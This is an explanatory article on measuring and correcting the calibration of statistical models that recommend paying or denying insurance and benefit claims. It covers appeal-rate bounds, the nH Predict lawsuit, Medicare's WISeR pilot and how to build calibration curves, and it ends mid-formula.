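# Calibration of AI systems that recommend paying or denying claims, and when over-confidence calls for retraining

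## Claims models, confidence and accuracy

A claim is a request for payment or benefit under a policy, a statute or a legal right. A claims model is a statistical model that estimates, from a claim's file, the probability that the claim is not payable. Insurers, benefit agencies and parties to lawsuits use these probabilities to recommend paying, settling or denying claims. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 claims with a score of 30% turn out not to be payable. When a model is over-confident, meaning its probabilities are more certain than the results justify, the operator can correct the probabilities or retrain the model, and the right choice depends on the cause. Few published studies measure the calibration of claims models. Most of the evidence comes from medical risk models, image classifiers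 and language models, so applying it to claims requires inference.

### One claim, from filing to recommendation

In an invented example, a woman has an MRI scan of her knee, and the imaging clinic sends her health insurer a claim for $1,400. The file holds a procedure code, a diagnosis code, a date, the clinic's identity, the amount and perhaps a page or two of clinical notes. Fixed rules, which involve no probabilities, first check whether the policy was in force on that date, whether the clinic has billed the same scan twice and whether the plan covers imaging.

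If the claim passes, it goes to the model. The insurer has fitted the model to many thousands of past claims, each with a record of whether it was payable. This fitting set the weights that the model uses to turn a claim file into a denial score, a number between 0 and 1 that is the model's estimate of the probability that the claim is not payable.

Suppose the knee scan scores 0.95. The software recommends denial if the score is above a cut-off, say 0.5, and payment if it is below. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer it recommends, which is the score *s* for a denial and 1 − *s* for a payment. With the cut-off at 0.5, confidence is always the larger of the two. The knee scan is a denial at 95% confidence, while a claim with a score of 0.10 is a payment at 90% confidence. A score of 0.55 also produces a denial, but at 55% confidence, which is little better than a coin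 toss. That difference is lost if the screen shows only the word "deny". Operators can set a different cut-off, depending on how serious each kind of mistake is.

After that, practice varies. The system may pay the claim at once, or send the file to an examiner, either with its recommendation or without one (a referral). If the examiner signs a denial, the woman receives a letter and can appeal.

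The same steps can run before a patient has had a scan. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools used in prior authorization, where the insurer approves a treatment in advance; in concurrent review, where it decides whether care should continue; and in decisions on claims for care already received.

Models used outside health insurance address different questions but give answers in the same form. A motor or property insurer may want to know whether a loss falls under the policy, a workers' compensation board whether an injury arose from work, and a benefit agency whether an applicant meets the statutory conditions. A litigant wants to know the chance that a court will uphold the claim, because the value of a settlement depends on it. A lawyer who puts the chance of winning at 0.7 and the likely award at $100,000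 values the case at $70,000 before costs. If the true chance is 0.5, the valuation is $20,000 too high, and the client may turn down a good offer.

### How widely insurers use claims models

The best figures for health insurers come from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are US state insurance regulators. Sixteen states sent out the survey on October 31, 2024, mainly to companies with more than $250 million in yearly premiums. Of the 93 companies that took part, 78 (84%) were using AI for some part of their business. This count is broad because it covers uses such as marketing and fraud detection, and because the survey's definition of AI includes generalized linear models, a family of regression methods much older than the current wave of AI.

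Fewer companies use AI for claims adjudication, the decision on a submitted claim. Thirty-one of 93 had it in production, and ten more expected to within a year. Mello and colleagues give a figure of 44%, which matches the two groups combined (41 of 93), so it is better read as the share of companies that already used AI for adjudication or expected to within a year.

Insurers report far more interest in using AI to approve requests than to deny them. Among the 76 companies that sell individual major medical cover, 52 told the NAIC that they use, plan to use or are exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. Nine reported the same for denial, with four in production. These counts are rough, since another table in the same report lists only 18 companies with any prior authorization AI in production. One insurer wrote that its model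 was meant to approve requests or pass them to a human, not to deny them. Such a model still scores every request, and a payable request that wrongly gets a high denial score misses the quick approval and has to wait for human review.

In the survey, 54 of 84 insurers said that none of their algorithms, leaving aside generalized linear models, runs without human intervention. Besides running without intervention, the survey form listed arrangements in which the model suggests an answer to a human who decides, or supplies information without suggesting an answer. When the model suggests an answer and the screen shows a confidence figure, the examiner weighs that figure as part of the decision.

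Motor insurers took up AI in claims work earlier. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) reported that 70% of companies in the NAIC's motor survey used AI for claims. For property insurance, *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that 54% of 194 companies did. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) also includes companies planning or exploring such use, and reports 80% for motor, 60% for home and 54% for health.

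However, "AI in claims" covers different jobs. Fifty motor insurers but only two home insurers used models to determine settlement amounts. According to Gaffney, home insurers mostly used models for triage and for subrogation (recovering the cost from whoever caused the loss), and only a couple were researching models for approval and denial. The percentages are also not exactly comparable across lines of insurance because, as Humphreys (2025) points out in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, the motor and home surveys left out generalized linear models.

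The NAIC's surveys cover insurers but not workers' compensation boards, benefit agencies or litigants. Adoption figures also don't show whether the models work. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, the public has no data showing whether AI makes insurance decisions better or worse.

### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

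Of the 84 health insurers that answered the questions on testing, 69 told regulators that they document the accuracy of their models' outcomes. This is only partly reassuring, because an accurate model can still produce confidence scores that don't match how often it is right.

Accuracy is the share of recommendations that are correct by a stated standard. It can be high for uninteresting reasons. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that deliver US Medicare benefits, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, by the figures that Stanford Health Policy gives. A program that approved everything would have agreed with those plans more than 93% of the time without telling any request from any other. (Whether the plans' own decisions were correct is a separate matter.)

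Discrimination is how well the scores rank non-payable claims above payable ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn non-payable claim has a higher score than a randomly drawn payable one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score leaves it unchanged.

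Calibration concerns the numerical values of a model's scores. An invented example shows how the properties differ. An insurer has 400 claims in four groups of 100, and careful review has established how many in each group are not payable. Three models score the groups as follows.

| Group of 100 claims | Not payable | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
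| Minor query | 30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Coding conflict | 70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Cover in doubt | 90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average score | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence | | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| AUC | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Models A and B put the groups in the same order and recommend the same answer on every claim, so their accuracy and AUC are identical, and no test of accuracy or ranking could tell them apart. But only model A's probabilities are correct. Of the claims it scores at 0.70, 70 in 100 are not payable. Model B scores those same claims at 0.84, and its average confidence is 92%, well above the 80% of its recommendations that are right.

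Humphreys lists confusion matrices (tables of right and wrong answers by type), the AUC and sensitivity among the tests that insurers named. None of these measures calibration. One company in the NAIC report compares bands of predicted risk with later outcomes, which comes close to a calibration check, but its models predict events such as hospital admission rather than whether a claim is payable. The standard tool for comparing predictions with outcomes is a calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against stated probability.

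### Over-confidence and over-prediction

Models B and C are both badly calibrated, in different ways. Model B is over-confident, meaning that its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy at that confidence. This happens throughout its range, with high scores that are too high and low scores that are too low. Its average score is still right, at 0.50, because these errors cancel out. Model C over-predicts, meaning that its average stated probability of an outcome is higher than the rate at which the outcome occurs. Its average score is 0.70 when half the claims are not payable, and every score is too high.

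Both faults make denials look safer than they are. Model B recommends denying 200 claims, and its scores imply that about 17 of those denials are mistaken, but the true number is 40. Model C recommends denying 300, because the minor queries now score above the cut-off. Its scores imply about 51 mistaken denials, but there are 110. An examiner who looked only at denials would see the same problem in both models.

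Models B and C differ in their payment recommendations. Model B is over-confident in its 200 payment recommendations too, since its scores imply 17 mistakes and it made 40. Model C is under-confident in its 100 payment recommendations, where its scores imply 30 mistakes and it made 10. An insurer that audits only its denials can therefore miss which fault its model has.

Models B and C need different corrections, which are easiest to see in odds, the score divided by one minus the score. Model B's odds are the square of the true odds in every group. For the coding conflicts, the true odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.3, and squaring them gives 5.4, which is a probability of 0.84. Taking the square root of model B's odds restores the true probabilities in every group and pulls scores at both ends towards the middle. Model C's odds are about 3.9 times the true odds in every group, so dividing them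 by 3.9 corrects them and lowers every score.

Applying each model's correction to the other improves the scores of the denials that prompted the repair but makes other claimants' scores worse. Dividing model B's odds by 2.3 brings the coding conflicts to the correct 0.70, but it also lowers the minor queries from 0.16 to 0.07, when their true rate is 0.30. Taking the square root of model C's odds leaves the coding conflicts at a tolerable 0.75, but it raises routine claims from 0.30 to 0.40, when only one in ten is not payable. Real models often have some of both faults, and an operator then has to estimate the two corrections together.

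A fault like model C's can arise without any mistake in the fitting. Suppose the insurer fitted the model to files from its investigations unit, where four in five claims were not payable, and then ran it on the general intake, where half are not payable. If nothing else differed between the two sets of files, the model's odds that a claim is not payable would be four times too high. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the claims a model was fitted to and the claims it is now used on.

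Recalibration adjusts a model's output probabilities, for example by dividing the odds or taking their square root, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Retraining fits the model's parameters again on new or enlarged data. Recalibrating model B would lower the score of every coding conflict by the same amount, so a payable knee scan in that group would still have the same score as the 70 claims that are not payable. Retraining could change the weight of the diagnosis code or the clinical notes, which might move that scan out of the group.

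## What counts as a correct denial

In the invented example, careful review had established which of the 400 claims were payable, but operators of real claims models rarely know this. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, but when an insurer denies a claim at 95% confidence, it closes the file, and nothing later shows whether the denial was right unless someone reopens it. Whether a claim is payable is also a judgement under a policy or a statute, so anyone checking calibration has to choose whose judgement counts.

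### Four possible standards

The insurer's own past decision is the easiest standard to obtain, since every closed file contains one. It measures how well a model predicts the decisions that the insurer's staff and rules would have produced. If the insurer wrongly denied a certain kind of claim, a model is scored as accurate for recommending denial of such claims and as mistaken for recommending payment.

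An appeal is better evidence because someone has reviewed the claim again, often with more documents. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer hears the first appeal, and an outside reviewer takes the cases where the insurer upholds its denial. The result shows whether a denial was upheld on appeal, but most denials are never appealed. An insurer may also reverse a denial because a missing document has arrived, or because the dispute would cost more than the claim.

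A settlement reflects what two parties will accept to avoid a trial. Suppose an insurer thinks a $100,000 liability claim has a 10% chance of success and expects to spend $20,000 on its defence. Fighting the claim would cost $30,000 on average, so settling for $25,000 makes sense even though the insurer still thinks the claim is probably invalid. A verdict decides validity, and it is the outcome a litigant wants to predict. But courts try only the disputes that the parties failed to settle, which are unlikely to be typical, and they hear evidence that wasn't in the original claim file.

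In a fresh expert review, people who had no part in the decision judge the claim against written rules. The best public example is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The auditors randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials issued by 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019. After they excluded 70 ineligible cases, coding experts checked the other 430 against the coverage rules, and physicians judged medical necessity in 162 of them. The auditors estimated that 13% of the prior authorization denials and 18% of the payment denials were for requests that met the rules.

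Expert review can mislead too, because reviewers see only what is in the file and the answer depends on which rules they apply. In one case, an insurer refused a CT scan because its own clinical criteria required an X-ray first. Medicare's rule for CT scans has no such requirement, so the denial was correct only under the insurer's criteria. Medicare's guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell whether it allowed the stricter criteria. A federal rule has since barred Medicare Advantage insurers from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, starting with the 2024 plan year.

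### Selective labels and the limits of appeal data

Appeal results are selective labels, outcomes observed only for some cases because earlier decisions determined which ones anyone checked. People who appeal may have stronger cases, more money at stake or a doctor willing to do the paperwork, so the error rate among their denials can't be used as the error rate among denials that weren't appealed.

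Appeal data set limits on the overall error rate. Suppose 12% of 1,000 denials are appealed and 80% of those 120 appeals succeed, so that 96 denials are overturned and 24 are upheld. Assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Nobody has checked the other 880, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.6% (96 wrong denials), if all 880 were right, to 97.6% (976 wrong denials), if all 880 were wrong.

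If *a* is the share of denials appealed and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of wrong denials lies between *ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*). This range is 1 − *a* wide, so it narrows only when a larger share of denials is appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both bounds equally.

The real figures are close to those in the worked example. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports national appeal rates, compiled from data insurers submitted to the government. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay.

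| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Range for the share of all denials that were wrong | Source of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% to 95.4% | KFF |

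The 2022 audit shows how much a random sample adds to appeals data. In 2019, the year its cases come from, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than 80% of the time. Those figures alone are consistent with anywhere from about 6% to more than 98% of denials being wrong, while the audit's estimate was 13%. In the audit, only 3% of denials were both wrong and reversed within three months, so about three wrongful denials still stood for every one that an insurer reversed. A rough calculation from these numbers puts the error rate among denials that nobody appealed at around 11%, far below the overturn rate on appeal. That rate would still affect many people, since Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024.

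### Whether an overturned denial was wrong

The bounds assume that appeals reverse wrong denials and uphold correct ones. The first part of that assumption has some support. In the audit sample, the insurer reversed every wrong prior authorization denial that the patient or provider appealed, though there were few such cases.

The other half, that an overturned denial must have been wrong, is weaker. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents needed to justify the service. In that case, the denial was correct based on the file at the time, even though the service was covered. The 2019 figures suggest this could be common. At least 6% of denials that year ended in a successful appeal, but the audit found only 3% that were both wrong and reversed. The comparison is loose because the audit covered 15 insurers and stopped counting after three months, and KFF counts partial reversals.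 If half the overturned denials were right when the insurer made them, the lower bound in the worked example falls from 9.6% to 4.8%.

Overturn rates also vary more than differences in accuracy would easily explain. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, 36% for long-term acute care hospitals, and 95% for skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials. Its first reviews may have been very poor, or it may have granted almost any appeal. In either case, appeal results this uniform can't distinguish correct denials from incorrect ones. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the federal reports ignored the context of denials, including missing documents.

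When a claim is missing documents, a score of 0.95 might be a fair estimate of the probability that the request fails on the present file but a bad estimate of the probability that the service isn't covered. The operator has to decide which of the two the score means before checking its calibration. An incomplete file may also call for a request for the missing documents rather than a denial.

### nH Predict and the "90% error rate"

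The best-known accuracy figure for a claims model comes from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that began in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes it as a proposed class action. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the program compares a patient with about six million past patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

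The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate" (quoted in Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 0.2% figure is far below the lowest appeal rate that KFF found at any large Medicare Advantage insurer, 1.6%, though KFF's figures cover prior authorization in general.

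If the 90% reversal rate and the 0.2% appeal rate are both accurate, and the 0.2% is a share of denials, then 20 of every 10,000 denials are appealed and 18 are overturned. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, so a 90% reversal rate is possible whether the tool is almost always right or almost always wrong.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found a similar figure for naviHealth, with insurers overturning 97% of the nursing facility denials that were appealed. These were all denials of admission, whereas the Lokken family's dispute was over when to stop paying for a stay already under way. LeadingAge, in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, treats the figure as the rate at which algorithms get decisions wrong, although it excludes denials that nobody appealed. The inspectors concluded more cautiously that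 some patients did not at first get care they needed, and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern.

UnitedHealth has said since 2023 that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. If so, even a true error rate for the denials would measure the whole process, not the program alone. A direct test of the program would compare predicted days with the days patients needed. But HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. If staff met it, actual stays would closely match the predictions whether or not the predictions were right, so they would not be a reliable measure of the days patients needed.

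No court has ruled on the tool's accuracy. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the contract claims to continue. Those claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised about how it would make decisions, so the plaintiffs could win them without proving any error rate. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that on March 9, 2026 a magistrate judge granted, wholly or partly, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests. The material includes records of how UnitedHealth's subsidiary built nH Predict. UnitedHealth had opposed the motion, and later obtained an extension to April 29. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to disclose expert declarations supporting class certification, which decides whether they can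 sue on behalf of other patients. The latest accounts report no decision on certification.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare began its own test of AI-assisted review on January 1, 2026. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, six technology companies review requests in six states for selected services, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. Mondaq (2026) reports a complaint by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied care.

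The public figures on WISeR don't measure accuracy, because a low approval rate could mean many wrongful denials or many requests that deserved denial. Officials estimated that 62% of Texas requests were approved on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Critics compare this with approval rates above 90% in Medicare Advantage. Traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, which approved about 77% of requests in 2024, are a closer comparison, though they covered different services.

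A study of the pilot's first six months has the same limitation. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in a research letter in *JAMA*, which HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarizes. Use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may never have been requested because doctors expected a long delay, and an audit of denials would miss those patients.

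*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), which draws on records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained by suing CMS, describes widespread delays and denials in the pilot and reports of harm to patients. Within three months, CMS had sent at least four of the six companies requests for information or corrective action plans over slow responses, technical failures and poor communication, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. These faults are serious, but they don't show how often a denial was wrong.

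### Models trained on past denials

Without better labels, a developer may train a model on the insurer's past decisions. Mello and colleagues warned against this in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary, they argued that algorithms trained this way will lock in the flaws of past coverage decisions. The model estimates the probability that the insurer would have denied the claim but reports it as the probability that the claim is not payable.

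A calibration test against the insurer's own decisions would miss wrong denials. Suppose a model gives 100 claims a score of 0.95 for denial, and the insurer denied 95 of them. The model appears perfectly calibrated. But if 13% of those denials were wrong, as in the 2022 audit, about 12 of the 95 claims should have been paid, and only 83 of the 100 should have been denied. The model is then over-confident by 12 percentage points. This assumes that errors are spread evenly across scores and that the insurer never paid a claim it should have denied.

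How much a model learns from errors in its training data depends on the kind of error. When a clerk overlooks a document, the mistake has little pattern and mostly adds noise to the data. A rule that requires an X-ray before every CT scan produces the same wrongful denial each time, and a model will learn it as reliably as it learns a valid rule. The audit found both kinds of error. In one case, a programming fault that caused a wrongful payment denial may have affected 163 other payment requests. Retraining on the same labels would teach the model the same errors.

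### Random audit samples

An audit sample is a random set of claims that reviewers decide again without seeing the model's recommendation, because they may defer to it. Drawing the claims at random solves the selection problem because a second look no longer depends on the claimant's persistence.

This remedy works better for claim decisions than for some others, because an insurer can usually reread the file of a denied claim, ask for what is missing, and find out whether the claim was payable. A bank can't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan without making the loan.

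A small sample can be enough to estimate how often denials are wrong. The 2022 audit used 247 prior authorization denials, and a rough calculation from its design gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The roughly 470,000 appeals in 2024 narrow the error rate only to a range 88 points wide. But the audit sampled only denials, and a calibration check also needs paid claims and enough claims at each score level. If about 10% of the recommendations in a band of scores are wrong, measuring that rate to within five points takes about 140 reviews, so ten such bands would need about 1,400. An operator can review more claims from the bands that matter most if the analysis then weights each band by its true size.

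Most of the cost is skilled labour. In the audit, 38% of the eligible cases needed a physician as well as a coding expert. If a coding review cost $50 and a physician's review cost $250 (both invented prices), reviewing 1,000 claims with that mix would cost about $145,000, before the cost of collecting records and training reviewers. Audits can also be slow. The results of this one came out in April 2022, almost three years after the denials, though an insurer auditing its own files should be able to work faster.

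Reviewers' mistakes can make a well-calibrated model look over-confident. Suppose 95 of 100 claims scored at 0.95 are truly not payable, and reviewers misjudge one in ten of both the payable and the non-payable claims. They will find about 86 claims not payable, and the model will seem nine points too confident. At low scores, the same errors make observed rates too high. The model then looks like model B, whose scores were too extreme at both ends.

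A second, independent review of some claims helps to correct for reviewers' errors. Two reviewers who each err independently on 10% of claims will disagree on 18%, so an analyst can estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate and adjust the results. This fails when reviewers make the same mistake, such as misreading a rule in the same way, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

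The procedure for settling disagreements also affects the result. In the 2022 audit, one physician could confirm a denial by judging the service unnecessary, but three had to agree to find a service necessary. That rule probably produced a lower estimate of wrongful denials than a majority vote would have. On some claims, competent reviewers will still disagree after reading the same file and the same rules. Recording the share of reviewers who would pay preserves that uncertainty. Forcing a consensus would make a model that scores such a claim near 0.5 look underconfident.

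## How a calibration curve is built and read

Once independent reviewers have decided the claims in an audit sample, the operator can compare their decisions with the model's scores on a calibration curve. Weather forecasters made this kind of comparison first. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1920 table that groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. The arithmetic is the same for claims, but the errors may differ in size from those found in other fields.

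### Building the curve

The operator starts with audited claims that the developer did not use in training. A model has already adapted to its training claims, including their accidental patterns, so testing it on them makes its scores look better than they are. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) gives the same warning about models that predict surgical risk.

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 such claims, drawn at random (the numbers are invented). An analyst divides them by denial score into five bins, each 0.2 wide, then calculates the average score in each bin and the share of its claims that reviewers found not payable.

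| Score band | Claims | Average score | Not payable | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.10 | 112 | 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 400 | 0.30 | 132 | 0.33 | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 122 | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 0.41 | 786 | 0.393 | |

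Each bin becomes a point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and its observed share on the vertical axis. The diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The model overstated the chance that a claim was not payable in bins below the line and understated it in bins above.

Each point's horizontal position should be the average score in its band, not the middle of the band. Silva Filho and colleagues show that plotting at the middle can move a point by up to half the band's width. Here the top band runs from 0.8 to 1, so its middle is 0.90, but the average score in it is 0.95. Plotting the point at 0.90 would shrink the visible gap from 15 percentage points to 10.

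The analyst then adds a vertical bar to each point to show its 95% interval and draws a histogram of the scores underneath. Without the histogram, a point based on 20 claims looks as reliable as one based on 800. *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification*, a study of slipped discs in the lower back, has a good example with five points, each with an interval bar and the number of patients beside it.

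The insurer's model is over-confident at both ends of the curve, although its mean score of 0.41 is close to the 39.3% of claims that were not payable. At the top, the scores for its 400 most confident denials implied 20 mistakes, and reviewers found 80. The fault is milder in the lowest band, where the model recommended paying 800 claims at 90% confidence. That implies 80 mistakes, and reviewers found 112.

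Some analysts plot confidence instead of the denial score, so the horizontal axis runs only from 0.5 to 1. That puts a payment at 90% confidence in the same bin as a denial at 90% confidence. If the payments are under-confident and the denials over-confident, the two errors can cancel. The denial score is the better axis for claims because wrongful payments and wrongful denials harm different people.

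### How sure the curve is

The interval for the top band is narrow because it holds 400 claims. If it held only 20, of which 16 were not payable, the observed share would still be 0.80, but the interval would run from 0.58 to 0.92, more than four times as wide. The insurer would know that between 8% and 42% of such denials were wrong, which is too vague for most decisions. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small groups than the usual formula of two standard errors either side.)

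The analyst can also ask how far the points would stray from the diagonal if the model were perfectly calibrated. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) distinguish confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve and show where the true curve could plausibly lie, from consistency bands, which surround the diagonal and show where a calibrated model's results would usually fall. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) quotes the forecasting researchers Bröcker and Smith's argument that consistency bands let a reader see at once how likely the observed frequencies would be if the stated probabilities were right.

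A calibrated model that scores 400 claims at 0.95 would usually make between about 12 and 29 mistakes, so 80 mistakes is far outside the expected range. With only 20 claims, it would make four or more mistakes about 1.6% of the time, and three or more about 8% of the time. Four mistakes in 20 are therefore some evidence of over-confidence, but the result would have been unremarkable if reviewers had decided one of those four claims differently.

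Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that both kinds of band assume independent cases. Claims often aren't independent. If 60 of the 80 wrong denials came from one clinic whose billing codes the model misread, they are closer to one mistake repeated 60 times than to 60 separate mistakes. The true uncertainty is then greater than the bars show, and the analyst should calculate it by resampling whole clinics instead of single claims.

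In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum for medical models of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it to produce a precise curve, but say this minimum needs more research. The insurer's sample meets it, with 786 claims not payable and 1,214 payable. But the minimum applies to the whole sample, so a sample can meet it and still have only 20 claims in the band that matters most.

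### Bins or a continuous curve

Equal-width bins are easy to explain, but the curve can depend heavily on where the bin edges fall. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three very different diagrams from the same forecasts. There were only 86 forecasts, so moving a few of them to the next bin could change a point on the curve a great deal.

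Equal-count bins put the same number of cases in each group, so no point on the curve is based on only a few claims. The usual choice is ten groups, as in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, which describes the method for predictions of hospital readmission. But the bins can be wide where scores are sparse. Five equal-count bins in the insurer's sample would merge the 0.50 and 0.70 groups into one, with an average score of 0.60 and an observed share of 0.555. The merged point would not show that all of the error comes from the higher-scoring half.

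More bins give finer detail but noisier points. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyzes this trade-off for models that predict a continuous quantity. In his simulation of 5,000 cases, the model's error swung up and down 50 times across the range. The test worked well only with a moderate number of bins, because the swings cancelled out when there were too few and noise hid them when there were too many. The same trade-off applies to pay-or-deny scores, although his formula for the number of bins does not. For models with two possible outcomes, *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that the best number of equal-width or equal-count bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so an operator would need eight times as many audited claims to justify twice as many bins.

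A continuous curve avoids fixed bins. A smoothing method such as loess estimates the observed share at each score from the claims with nearby scores, but the analyst has to choose how much to smooth. Isotonic regression instead finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down, by pooling neighbouring groups of claims when the observed share falls as the score rises. If 200 claims scored around 0.70 had an observed share of 0.61 and the 200 scored just above them had 0.55, the method would pool them into a flat stretch at 0.58. It repeats this until no drops remain, so the data determine the bins and two analysts will get the same curve.

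In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the isotonic curve came closer to the true curve than any binning method they tried, at every sample size. Those simulated forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so the true curve always rose, as isotonic regression assumes. That assumption could fail for a claims model. If a software fault gave scores near 1 to a batch of plainly payable claims, the true curve would drop at the top, and isotonic regression would show the drop as a level stretch. A level stretch is a warning, but it understates the problem. Drawing the binned points over the isotonic curve guards against underestimating the drop.

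Isotonic regression can also be used to recalibrate scores. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the adjusted scores have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them. Because the method guarantees this result, it does not show that the scores are calibrated on new claims, and an operator needs a separate sample to test that.

### Common shapes

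A model over-predicts if its curve lies entirely below the diagonal, like model C in the earlier example. A curve entirely above the diagonal means the model under-predicts, and an insurer using it would pay too many claims that it didn't owe.

An over-confident model has a curve flatter than the diagonal, starting above it and ending below it, as the curve for the insurer's 2,000 claims does. Bedford and colleagues describe an example from surgery, in which a model predicts a risk near 100% for a group of patients when 75% of them have the outcome, and near 0% for a group when 25% have it. The model's mid-range predictions may still be reliable. An under-confident model has a curve steeper than the diagonal, because its scores stay too close to the middle.

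Some models are miscalibrated only at one end of the curve. Suppose the first four bands in the insurer's table had been exactly right, and only the top band was off, with an observed rate of 0.80 against a score of 0.95. The error would affect one claim in five, and staff are least likely to question those claims. It would also be hard to correct with a simple formula. The best formula that shifts and rescales all the log-odds together would lower the accurate scores of 0.70 to about 0.57 and still leave the top scores too high, at about 0.86.

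### Intercept and slope

Statisticians often reduce the curve to two numbers. They start with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. On this scale 0.5 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes 2.94 and 0.05 becomes −2.94. They then fit a straight line:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

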